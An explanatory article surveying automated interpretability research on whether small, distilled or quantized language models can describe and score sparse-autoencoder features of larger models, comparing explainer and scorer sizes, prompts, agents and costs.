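# Can small or compressed language models explain the internals of much larger ones?

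## How one language model explains the inside of another

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in words what the internal parts of another respond to, and a model then checks that description on new text. It is part of the wider study of what neural networks learn. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so anyone who wants to know what it has learned has to examine it after training.

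The usual method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The team, working at OpenAI, had GPT-4 (the explainer) write and then grade a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (the subject model). GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the common estimate for GPT-4 as about 1.75 trillion, which would make the explainer more than a thousand times the size of the subject. But OpenAI's stated longer-term aim was to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment. A developer has no larger model to explain its largest one, so this kind of oversight may need an explainer no bigger than the subject, and perhaps a good deal smaller.

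### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention modules carry information from one token to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the model produces for a given token. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP that has one activation per token and "fires" when that activation is clearly above zero.

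Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. No short description covers all of these. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because no operation there singles them out and a concept may lie along any direction.

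The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks, including one that stores five concepts in two dimensions. The five directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but this does little harm if each concept is rare. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues show how with a small calculation, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off and receives four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average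 loss (the penalty that training minimises) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

For this reason researchers often describe features in place of neurons, and the commonest tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the subject's activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out its plain form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

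f = ReLU(E x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = D f + c  (decoder)

Here x is the subject's activation on one token, a list of d numbers. E is the encoder matrix, with m rows and d columns, and b is a list of m offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, is a list of m feature activations, where m is much larger than d. D is the decoder matrix, with d rows and m columns, and c is a list of d offsets. The output, x̂, is the SAE's approximation of x. Column i of D is the direction of feature i in the subject's activation space.

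*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains the SAE to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + … + fₘ). The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and α sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D to match, without making f any sparser. Typically fewer than 1% of features are active on a given input. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way.

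Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, and they can be quite specific. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for the apostrophe in "I'll" or "we'll" and another for the apostrophe in "don't" or "won't". However, Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that start from different random numbers often share fewer than half their features, so the features are not a fixed list of the subject model's concepts. They also describe features with unexpected gaps. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature covers that word instead. Such a gap makes an otherwise sensible description inaccurate through no fault of the explainer, whatever its size.

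### From text to a tested description

Suppose an SAE feature fires on "stop", but only when "don't" comes just before it. The 2023 OpenAI team found a real "don't stop" neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering it and with being the first on the team to notice that the explanations were too broad.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record when each feature fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256. Suppose one stretch contains the sentence "Please don't stop at the next bus stop", and count each word as a token. At the "stop" after "don't", the feature's row of E multiplied by x might be 11, and adding an offset of −3 gives an activation of 8. At the "stop" after "bus", the product might be only 2, so the sum is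 −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Although the word is the same, x differs because attention has brought in information about the words before it.

Next, the explainer is given passages on which the feature fired and writes a description of the feature. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens in brackets and their activation strengths listed below, and asked for a concise description. In this standard form, the explainer receives only text and activation strengths, not the subject's weights or the vector x. For the invented feature, it might write "the word 'stop'", which fits every passage it received but is too broad. A better description is "'stop' directly after 'don't'".

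Finally a scorer tests the description on text that the explainer has not seen. One kind of scorer, the simulator, reads the description and predicts an activation for every token. With made-up numbers, the bus-stop sentence gives:

| | Please | don't | stop | at | the | next | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
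| Predicted from "'stop' directly after 'don't'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In this example, it is 1 for the fitting description and about 0.65 for the broad one. Other scorers answer yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, so the broad description would lead it to wrongly accept "The bus stop is closed". In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

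The results depend on the test text. The two descriptions make identical predictions on a sentence where "stop" appears only after "don't". Randomly chosen passages are no better, because few of them contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues warn that such passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a description strictly, as the claim that the neuron fires on "all and only" the texts that match it. The description "the word 'stop'" fails on "only", while one such as "the phrase 'please don't stop'" would fail on "all". Real explainers make both kinds of error, in large part because of which passages they are shown. When the explainer used by Paulo and colleagues was shown only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the concept of a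 buffer. When it was shown passages from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample led the explainer to miss a clear pattern about food and write something vague about prepositions and articles. That description had a detection accuracy of 0.54, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.89 for the one based on the strongest activations.

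The labels alone don't always show which one is right. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with machine-written labels, lists a GPT-2 Small feature that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled as instances of the word "stop" and GPT-4o mini labelled as phrases about stopping or cessation. The broader label is better if the feature also fires on "cease", which only a test on suitable text can establish. A poor score can be due to either the explainer or the SAE. Kim and colleagues separate explainer failures, such as "missed context", where the description omits something about the setting that the passages share, from SAE failures, where the passages have no coherent pattern to describe. Comparisons of explainers therefore need to test each one on the same features.

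### Three models, three sizes

The subject, explainer and scorer can each be large or small, and Bills and colleagues ran separate experiments on the size of each. Later work often uses one model as both explainer and scorer. When experimenters shrink that model, the score could fall because the descriptions are worse or because the scorer is worse at using them. To tell which, they have to hold either the explainer or the scorer fixed.

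The size ratio is the explainer's parameter count divided by the subject's. For GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL it was roughly 1,170, if the estimate of GPT-4's size is right. When Paulo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model explain Gemma 2 9B, it was about 8. If the overseer is to be the smaller model, the relevant ratios are below 1. For example, a 7-billion-parameter explainer and a 70-billion-parameter subject would have a ratio of 0.1.

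The ratio is a crude measure all the same. By the developer's account, which Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, relays, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 beats the previous generation's 397-billion-parameter model on all the major coding benchmarks. A newer explainer can evidently be smaller than its subject and no less capable, at least at some things. The older model also uses only 17 billion of its parameters on any one token. The ratio between the two is 0.07 on total parameters and 1.6 on active ones. With closed models there may be no ratio to compute. Neuronpedia carries a feature of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 whose label comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light commercial model of undisclosed size. (The label is no advertisement for the practice. It consists of the model's rambling notes on possible answers, and it breaks off before choosing one.)

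A "small" model may have fewer parameters, or it may be distilled or quantized. A distilled model is trained on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, so that it does a particular job better than its size would suggest. One example is the 8-billion-parameter explainer that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gives a size ratio of 1. A quantized model has the same number of parameters as the original but stores each with fewer bits. Willison lists Qwen3.6-27B at 55.6 gigabytes in full and ran a quantized copy of 16.8 gigabytes. Quantization does not change the size ratio and is easy to overlook. For example, Paulo and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter explainer at 4 bits in many of their experiments.

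It isn't obvious how much any of this should matter, because an explainer does not have to do what the subject does. To describe the "don't stop" feature, it has to notice a pair of words in 40 short passages, and those passages would look much the same whether the subject had one billion parameters or a trillion. Paulo and colleagues argue that describing a feature by the texts that activate it means approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when a highly capable subject is doing difficult work. They think some features will stay easy to describe by their effect on the subject's output instead. They also expect their 32-token passages to miss features that depend on longer text, and say that longer passages would require either fewer examples or a much more powerful explainer. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts humans have no words for, and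 a larger explainer would not obviously help with those.

### Why anyone wants a small explainer

The simplest reason is the number of features. A single SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, according to Kim and colleagues, and one model can have many SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million features from GPT‑4 alone. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions with their 70-billion-parameter explainer costs $200 per million features, so 16 million would cost about $3,200. Checking those descriptions by detection scoring would cost far more at their prices, about $94,000 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and $880,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

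Small models also run on hardware that a laboratory or an outside auditor already owns, so data about an unreleased model can stay on their own machines. Running a model locally also gives access to the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its prompt. The more efficient way of running a simulator needs these probabilities, and Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading closed models do not supply them. Some people would also rather rely on a small model they have reason to trust than on another frontier system.

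## How much the size of the explainer matters

In OpenAI's 2023 test of explainer size, which Steven Bills ran, average scores rose as the explainer became more capable. Atkinson and Feucht add that the scores rose slowly. Even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and most of them scored poorly. Only just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8.

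Scores also fell steeply as the subject grew, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI guessed that later layers may be harder to explain. In the OpenAI team's main experiment, the explainer was larger than the subject, but the team hoped eventually to use a small explainer on a large subject, since an explainer more powerful than its subject may itself be hard to trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* (2023) quotes their hope that "using smaller trustworthy models for assistance" might scale to a full audit.

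### An 8-billion-parameter explainer and a 70-billion one

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested explainers on 350 SAE features of GPT-2 and again found that better models write better descriptions. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, then published a fuller comparison using more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. The explainers were Llama 3.1 8B (0.9 times Gemma's size), Llama 3.1 70B (about 8 times), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (size undisclosed) and a human. The team scored each description on 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 that do not. The human described only 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover only 100.

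The study also used an embedding score, alongside fuzzing, detection and simulation. A 400-million-parameter model turns the description and each passage into a list of numbers, and the score is the chance that an activating passage lies closer to the description than a non-activating one. For each explainer, the table gives the median score.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
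|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Share of the 70B model's gain that the 8B model keeps | 76% | 83% | 81% | 90% |

The last row divides the 8B model's gain over a random description by the 70B model's gain. For fuzzing, this is (0.70 − 0.51) / (0.76 − 0.51), or 76%. So an explainer slightly smaller than its subject achieved roughly four-fifths of the gain of one almost nine times its size. The benefit seems to level off above 70 billion parameters, because Claude did about as well as the 70B model, though Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for Claude. The human was clearly ahead only on simulation, the kind of score on which people also beat GPT-4 in 2023.

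The fuzzing and detection figures may be unreliable. Paulo and colleagues also compared scorers of different sizes, and their figures for the 8B model as a scorer are identical, down to the quartiles, to those for the 8B model as an explainer. The 70B rows should match because the baseline used that model as both explainer and scorer, but that doesn't apply to the 8B rows, so the same run may have ended up in both tables. The embedding score avoids this problem because it does not use a Llama model as scorer, and by that measure the share is 81%.

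A bigger limitation is that medians cannot show whether the small model is slightly worse on every feature or useless on some. Suppose it matched the 70B model on four features in five, chosen at random, and did no better than a random description on the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, its lower quartile, median and upper quartile for fuzzing would be about 0.59, 0.72 and 0.83. The reported figures are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.81. A loss of 0.06 on every feature fits slightly better, but not by enough to rule out the other case. An auditor looking for one dangerous feature could probably still use an explainer that is always a little vague, but one that fails completely on a fifth of features would be much more worrying.

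Scores for single features are very noisy, which makes it hard to compare the two explainers feature by feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures this noise with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the experimenter changes something else. The team kept the scorer fixed and swapped the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, two light commercial models of undisclosed size. For detection, the intraclass correlation was 0.75 on features of Pythia-160M and 0.85 on features of Apertus-8B. When the team instead drew a fresh random sample of activating examples, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07, although average scores stayed fairly stable. A feature that a small explainer seems to get wrong might therefore score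 well on the next sample, so identifying the features it fails on requires repeating the test several times.

The scorer can also hide a difference between explainers. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared descriptions of 50 features from an SAE trained on astronomy abstracts. It reports that descriptions by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted activations from them. The paper concludes that predicting activations may be harder than describing features, but GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been unable to use the better descriptions.

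### Explainers below 8 billion parameters

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested smaller explainers, down to 1 billion parameters. Their subject was Gemma 2 2B, with features from one SAE, and GPT-4o mini did the scoring. One of their measures, clarity, tests whether a description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. The scorer writes new texts from the description, and the clarity score is

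clarity = |2p − 1|

where p is the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than an unrelated text does. If the description is useless, p is about 0.5 and clarity is about 0. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts, which the scorer sorts by whether they fit the description. Purity measures how far strong activations are limited to texts that fit.

| Explainer | Size ratio | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
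|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 35 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The 3B model does nearly as well as the 8B model, and on clarity the 70B model is only slightly ahead of both. The 1B model does much worse than the 3B model, partly because it often failed to give its answer in a consistent format. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a model of that size could recognise the patterns if it had learned to follow the instructions.

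These results suggest that an explainer needs a minimum level of ability to do the task reliably, and that extra size beyond that point brings modest gains. All the explainers in both comparisons date from 2024, and newer models may reach that level with fewer parameters.

### Size compared with prompts and examples

Someone with a fixed budget could pay for a larger explainer or give a smaller one better material. Paulo and colleagues tested several such changes on Gemma 2 9B, using the 70B model as the explainer in every test except the one comparing explainer sizes.

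| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 70B explainer instead of 8B | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| 40 example passages instead of 10 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Passages from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Activation strengths shown in the prompt | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Chain of thought | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The choice of passages and the number of passages each matter about half as much as increasing the explainer from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the two, and going from 40 passages to 60 brought no further improvement. An 8B explainer might also benefit less, because a weaker model might miss the pattern in a longer and more varied prompt.

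Chain of thought, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, did not help. EleutherAI had found the same in its earlier work. The explainer tended to overthink and focus on irrelevant details, which made its descriptions vague. EleutherAI suggested that the model's size and quantization might be the cause. Neither test used a model trained for extended reasoning, as many current models are, so this result may be out of date.

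Puri and colleagues found larger effects from the prompt. Adding 20 worked examples of the whole task raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81, while replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o raised clarity by 0.11 and responsiveness by 0.05. Showing the explainer 50 activating passages instead of 5 raised clarity by 0.04, as much as replacing the 8B model with the 70B one. With a reworked prompt and cleaner text, their descriptions reached a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for those already on Neuronpedia for the same SAE. A carefully prompted small model could plausibly beat a carelessly prompted large one, although none of these studies tested this directly.

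### Explainers that run experiments

The explainers described so far read a set of passages once and write an answer. An agent can go back to the subject model, test new text and revise its description. OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2023. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them, which raised the scores.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a more elaborate loop around GPT-5. It starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and drafts several competing descriptions. For each description, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the description is right, runs the sentence through the subject model and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another sentence. For one feature of Qwen3 4B, the one-shot description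 was English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot descriptions, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B. They had a model write new sentences from each description and measured the share that activated the feature to at least half of its highest known level. Averaged over the twelve pairs of model and layer, this share rose from 0.30 with one-shot descriptions to 0.59 with SAGE. The simulation score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The first measure may favor SAGE, because its agent also writes sentences to activate the feature as it works, but the gains are large and appear for all three models.

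Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result with Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in Anthropic's range at the time. They first checked 50 one-shot descriptions of Gemma 2 2B features by hand and judged that 19 failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the input when the feature was about what the model would output next. They then gave Haiku tools to test its hypotheses, look for counterexamples and amplify a feature to see its effect. On 27 features, Haiku with these tools averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for the one-shot method. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description did better than either.

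Over runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, the agent lost track of earlier findings and often stuck with a bad hypothesis instead of starting again. On one feature it spent 45 attempts rewording its answer to gain 2 percentage points. It sometimes found a correct description and then refined it into a worse one. On features where the one-shot method had failed, though, the agent's descriptions could be better in ways that did not raise their scores. Human experts, who wrote careful descriptions with exceptions and edge cases, averaged only 67.6%.

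Neither study ran the same agent with explainers of different sizes, so they don't directly show whether iteration makes up for a smaller model. Iteration clearly helped GPT-5 and did not help Haiku, but the two teams used different measures, and even GPT-5 gained little on the simulation score. I think the failures reflect a general problem with long tasks, where weak models struggle to keep track of evidence and know when to stop. An agent may therefore need a more capable explainer than the one-shot method does. Work on the approach continues, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop to generate, refine and rank hypotheses about Gemma 2 2B features.

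Agents also cost far more. EleutherAI's one-shot prompt used about 960 tokens and the answer about 30. At July 2024 prices, a million descriptions cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens for a single turn. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or $390,000 to $1.7 million per million features. That is roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimate for their 70B explainer. For one-shot descriptions, a smaller explainer can therefore save at most about $200 per million features compared with a 70B model. The savings would be much larger for agents, but that is also where it is least clear that a small model can do the work.

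### The size ratios tested so far

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains explainers of the same size as their subjects, up to 27 billion parameters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a trained Llama 3.1 70B explained Llama 3.1 8B less well than a trained copy of the 8B model did. The explainers in both papers also take in the subject's activations, which a copy of the subject may be able to read more easily, so the 70B and 8B explainers differ in more than size.

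| Study | Explainer | Subject | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 (estimated 1,750B) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | about 1,170 |
| Puri and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B | Gemma 2 2B | 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 35 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.9 and 8 |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 and 9 |
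| *SAEExplainer* | Same size as the subject | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and 27B | 1 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini | Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B | undisclosed |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B | undisclosed |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 2 2B | undisclosed |

The lowest known ratio of explainer size to subject size is 0.5, for the 1B model that often failed to format its answers. No published test appears to have a 7B model describe the features of a 70B one, or to use a similar ratio. There also seems to be no 2026 comparison of current small models as explainers. Recent work still tends to use mid-sized ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B write descriptions and test each other's, but they are too close in size to show how size affects the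 results.

Any claim about a ratio of 0.1 is therefore an extrapolation, and it depends on whether larger subjects' features are harder to describe. The evidence is mixed. EleutherAI's descriptions scored worse for Llama 3 8B than for GPT-2, either because the SAE had fewer features relative to the model's size or because its features needed more complex descriptions. With later SAEs, Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B, so a larger subject is not always a problem.

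Larger models also tend to get larger dictionaries, with narrower features. Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose when the dictionary for Gemma 2 9B grew from 16,000 to 131,000 features. Puri and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma 2 2B, where clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 between 16,000 and 65,000 features. The tests may explain the difference. A vague description is often enough to tell an activating passage from a random one, but it may not be enough to write new text that activates a narrow feature. If so, a small explainer could score well on detection while its descriptions of a large model became less precise.

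Paulo and colleagues also tested their idea of describing features by their effect on the subject's output, using Llama 3.1 8B to explain Gemma 2 9B. They amplified a feature and showed the explainer ten prompts, each with the next tokens whose probability had risen most. A list full of words such as "her" and "she" makes the pattern easy to spot. The resulting descriptions scored better than random ones, and many features that had done badly on fuzzing did well here. They did not try a larger explainer on the same task, so we don't know how much the 8B model missed.

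A direct test would keep one small explainer and one scorer fixed and vary only the subject model. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs would make this possible. With a 4-billion-parameter explainer, the ratio of explainer size to subject size would range from about 15 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.15 for the largest.

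## How much the size of the scorer matters

Most of the explainer comparisons above used one fairly capable scorer throughout, which is expensive. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, checking descriptions by detection with their 70B model costs about 29 times as much as writing them. A small scorer would therefore save far more money than a small explainer, if its scores were still informative.

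### The simulation score

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation over all the tokens of all the test passages together:

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the true activation on token t, sₜ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect prediction gives 1 and an unrelated one gives about 0.

In the 2023 OpenAI experiments, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Real activations run on a different scale, but this doesn't affect the score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves that the score stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by a positive constant or has the same constant added to it. Distorting the predictions' relative sizes does change the score. For example, if the true activations are 0, 1 and 2, predictions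 of 0, 1 and 4 score 0.96.

There are two ways to get the predictions. In the token-by-token method, the simulator reads the description and the passage up to one token, predicts a number for that token, and then starts again for the next one. A 32-token passage takes 32 runs. In the all-at-once method, the experimenter puts the whole passage in the prompt, one token to a line, with the word "unknown" where each activation would go. The simulator writes nothing. As it processes a prompt, a language model computes at every position how probable each possible next token is, so the experimenter can look up the probability it gave to each number at each "unknown". The prediction is the weighted average

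sₜ = Σ k · pₜ(k) / Σ pₜ(k), for k from 0 to 10

where pₜ(k) is the probability of the number k at token t. Suppose the model gives "0" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.3 and "10" a probability of 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over other words. The prediction is (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.8, or 4.25.

One run now covers the whole passage. Closed models seldom supply these probabilities, so the single-run method works best with models that people can run themselves, which tend to be smaller. Chen used it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and processed 11,590 passages in 2 hours and 10 minutes on a single GPU, which was idle for most of that time. Chen first collected only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and 21 of 100 trial passages failed because at some position none of the 20 was a number. Collecting the top 100 fixed nearly all of these failures.

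Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against ablation scoring, a test that takes more compute, and found it a reasonable substitute. In ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, the experimenter replaces a neuron's activations inside the subject model with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. The score is 1 minus this shift divided by the shift from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. It is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they shift it as much as the average does.

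The same team also tested simulators of different sizes, usually on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Larger simulators did better, but none did as well as people.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues argue that a test doesn't need a number for every token. An SAE feature is zero on almost all text, so a description that only separates active text from inactive text accounts for most of the variation. They propose several tests based on this that take less compute.

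For detection, the scorer receives the description and five passages in random order, and returns a list of five ones and zeros marking whether the feature fires in each passage. It does not have to identify where in a passage the feature fires. The score is the share of correct answers, so with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

Fuzzing uses the same format but marks some tokens, and in the incorrect items the marked tokens did not activate the feature. The scorer should accept an item only if every marked token fits the description. In the bus-stop sentence, a scorer given the description "'stop' directly after 'don't'" should accept a mark on the first "stop" and reject one on the second. A description that includes the right word but omits the context can still do well on fuzzing, because randomly placed marks seldom land on that word.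 Detection is more likely to reveal the omission, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

The embedding score uses only the similarity between the description and each passage, and involves no questions. Suppose two activating passages have similarities of 0.62 and 0.48, and two non-activating passages have 0.50 and 0.31. Pairing each activating passage with each non-activating one gives four pairs. The activating passage is more similar to the description in three of them, so the score is 0.75.

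All three tests are less demanding than simulation. EleutherAI says smaller models can do detection reliably because it is closer to the tasks language models see in training and needs fewer worked examples. Fuzzing may be harder. In EleutherAI's tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scorer was very poor at rejecting wrongly marked passages, and the team suspected the task was too hard.

The saving is large in any case. These are EleutherAI's figures from July 2024 for scoring five passages per feature:

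| | Detection or fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 778 | 24,075 |
| Output tokens | 12 | 1,598 |
| Time on one GPU with a quantized Llama 3 70B | 4.3 seconds | 73.9 seconds |
| Price per million features, GPT-4o mini | $125 | $4,700 |
| Price per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,540 | $96,000 |

Software that forced the model to answer in a valid format took up part of the simulation time, and the all-at-once method would avoid this. With 200 passages per feature, as in the explainer comparison by Paulo and colleagues, every price is 40 times as high. Detection with GPT-4o mini then costs $5,000 per million features, and simulation costs $188,000.

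The tests that need less compute than simulation don't seem to be worse. Paulo and colleagues report agreement with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the tests are not interchangeable. Across 600 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.33 for the embedding score. The embedding score correlated much more strongly with detection, at 0.71.

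The 400-million-parameter embedding model is about 4% of the size of Gemma 2 9B. No explainer tested so far has been nearly as small relative to the model it explains. Replacing the embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly change the scores, although Paulo and colleagues say they had not looked into this much. The small model may be good enough, or both models may miss fine distinctions such as that between "stop" and "don't stop".

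### Smaller scorers on the same descriptions

Paulo and colleagues tested the effect of scorer size by giving three scorers the same descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features. The table shows the median scores they published.

| Scorer | Size relative to Gemma 2 9B | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
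| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Simulation scores keep rising up to Claude, and Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the task. Fuzzing and detection scores do not improve beyond 70B parameters.

The 8B fuzzing and detection figures are the ones that duplicate the table of explainers. An earlier version of the paper shows where they probably came from, because it lists all four combinations of the 8B and 70B models:

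| Explainer | Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 70B | 8B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8B | 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8B | 8B | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The figure of 0.70 belongs to the 8B explainer, so the earlier comparison of explainers stands. The 8B scorer should have 0.69 on both tests, which is a small correction. (Its simulation result has different quartiles in the paper's two tables and looks like a separate run.)

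The four combinations are more informative than either published table because they separate the effect of the scorer's size from that of the explainer's. Shrinking only the scorer lowers the fuzzing score by 0.07 and the detection score by 0.05, even though the descriptions are the same. Shrinking only the explainer lowers them by 0.06 and 0.04. Using the 8B model for both jobs lowers the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.67, but only part of that drop comes from worse descriptions.

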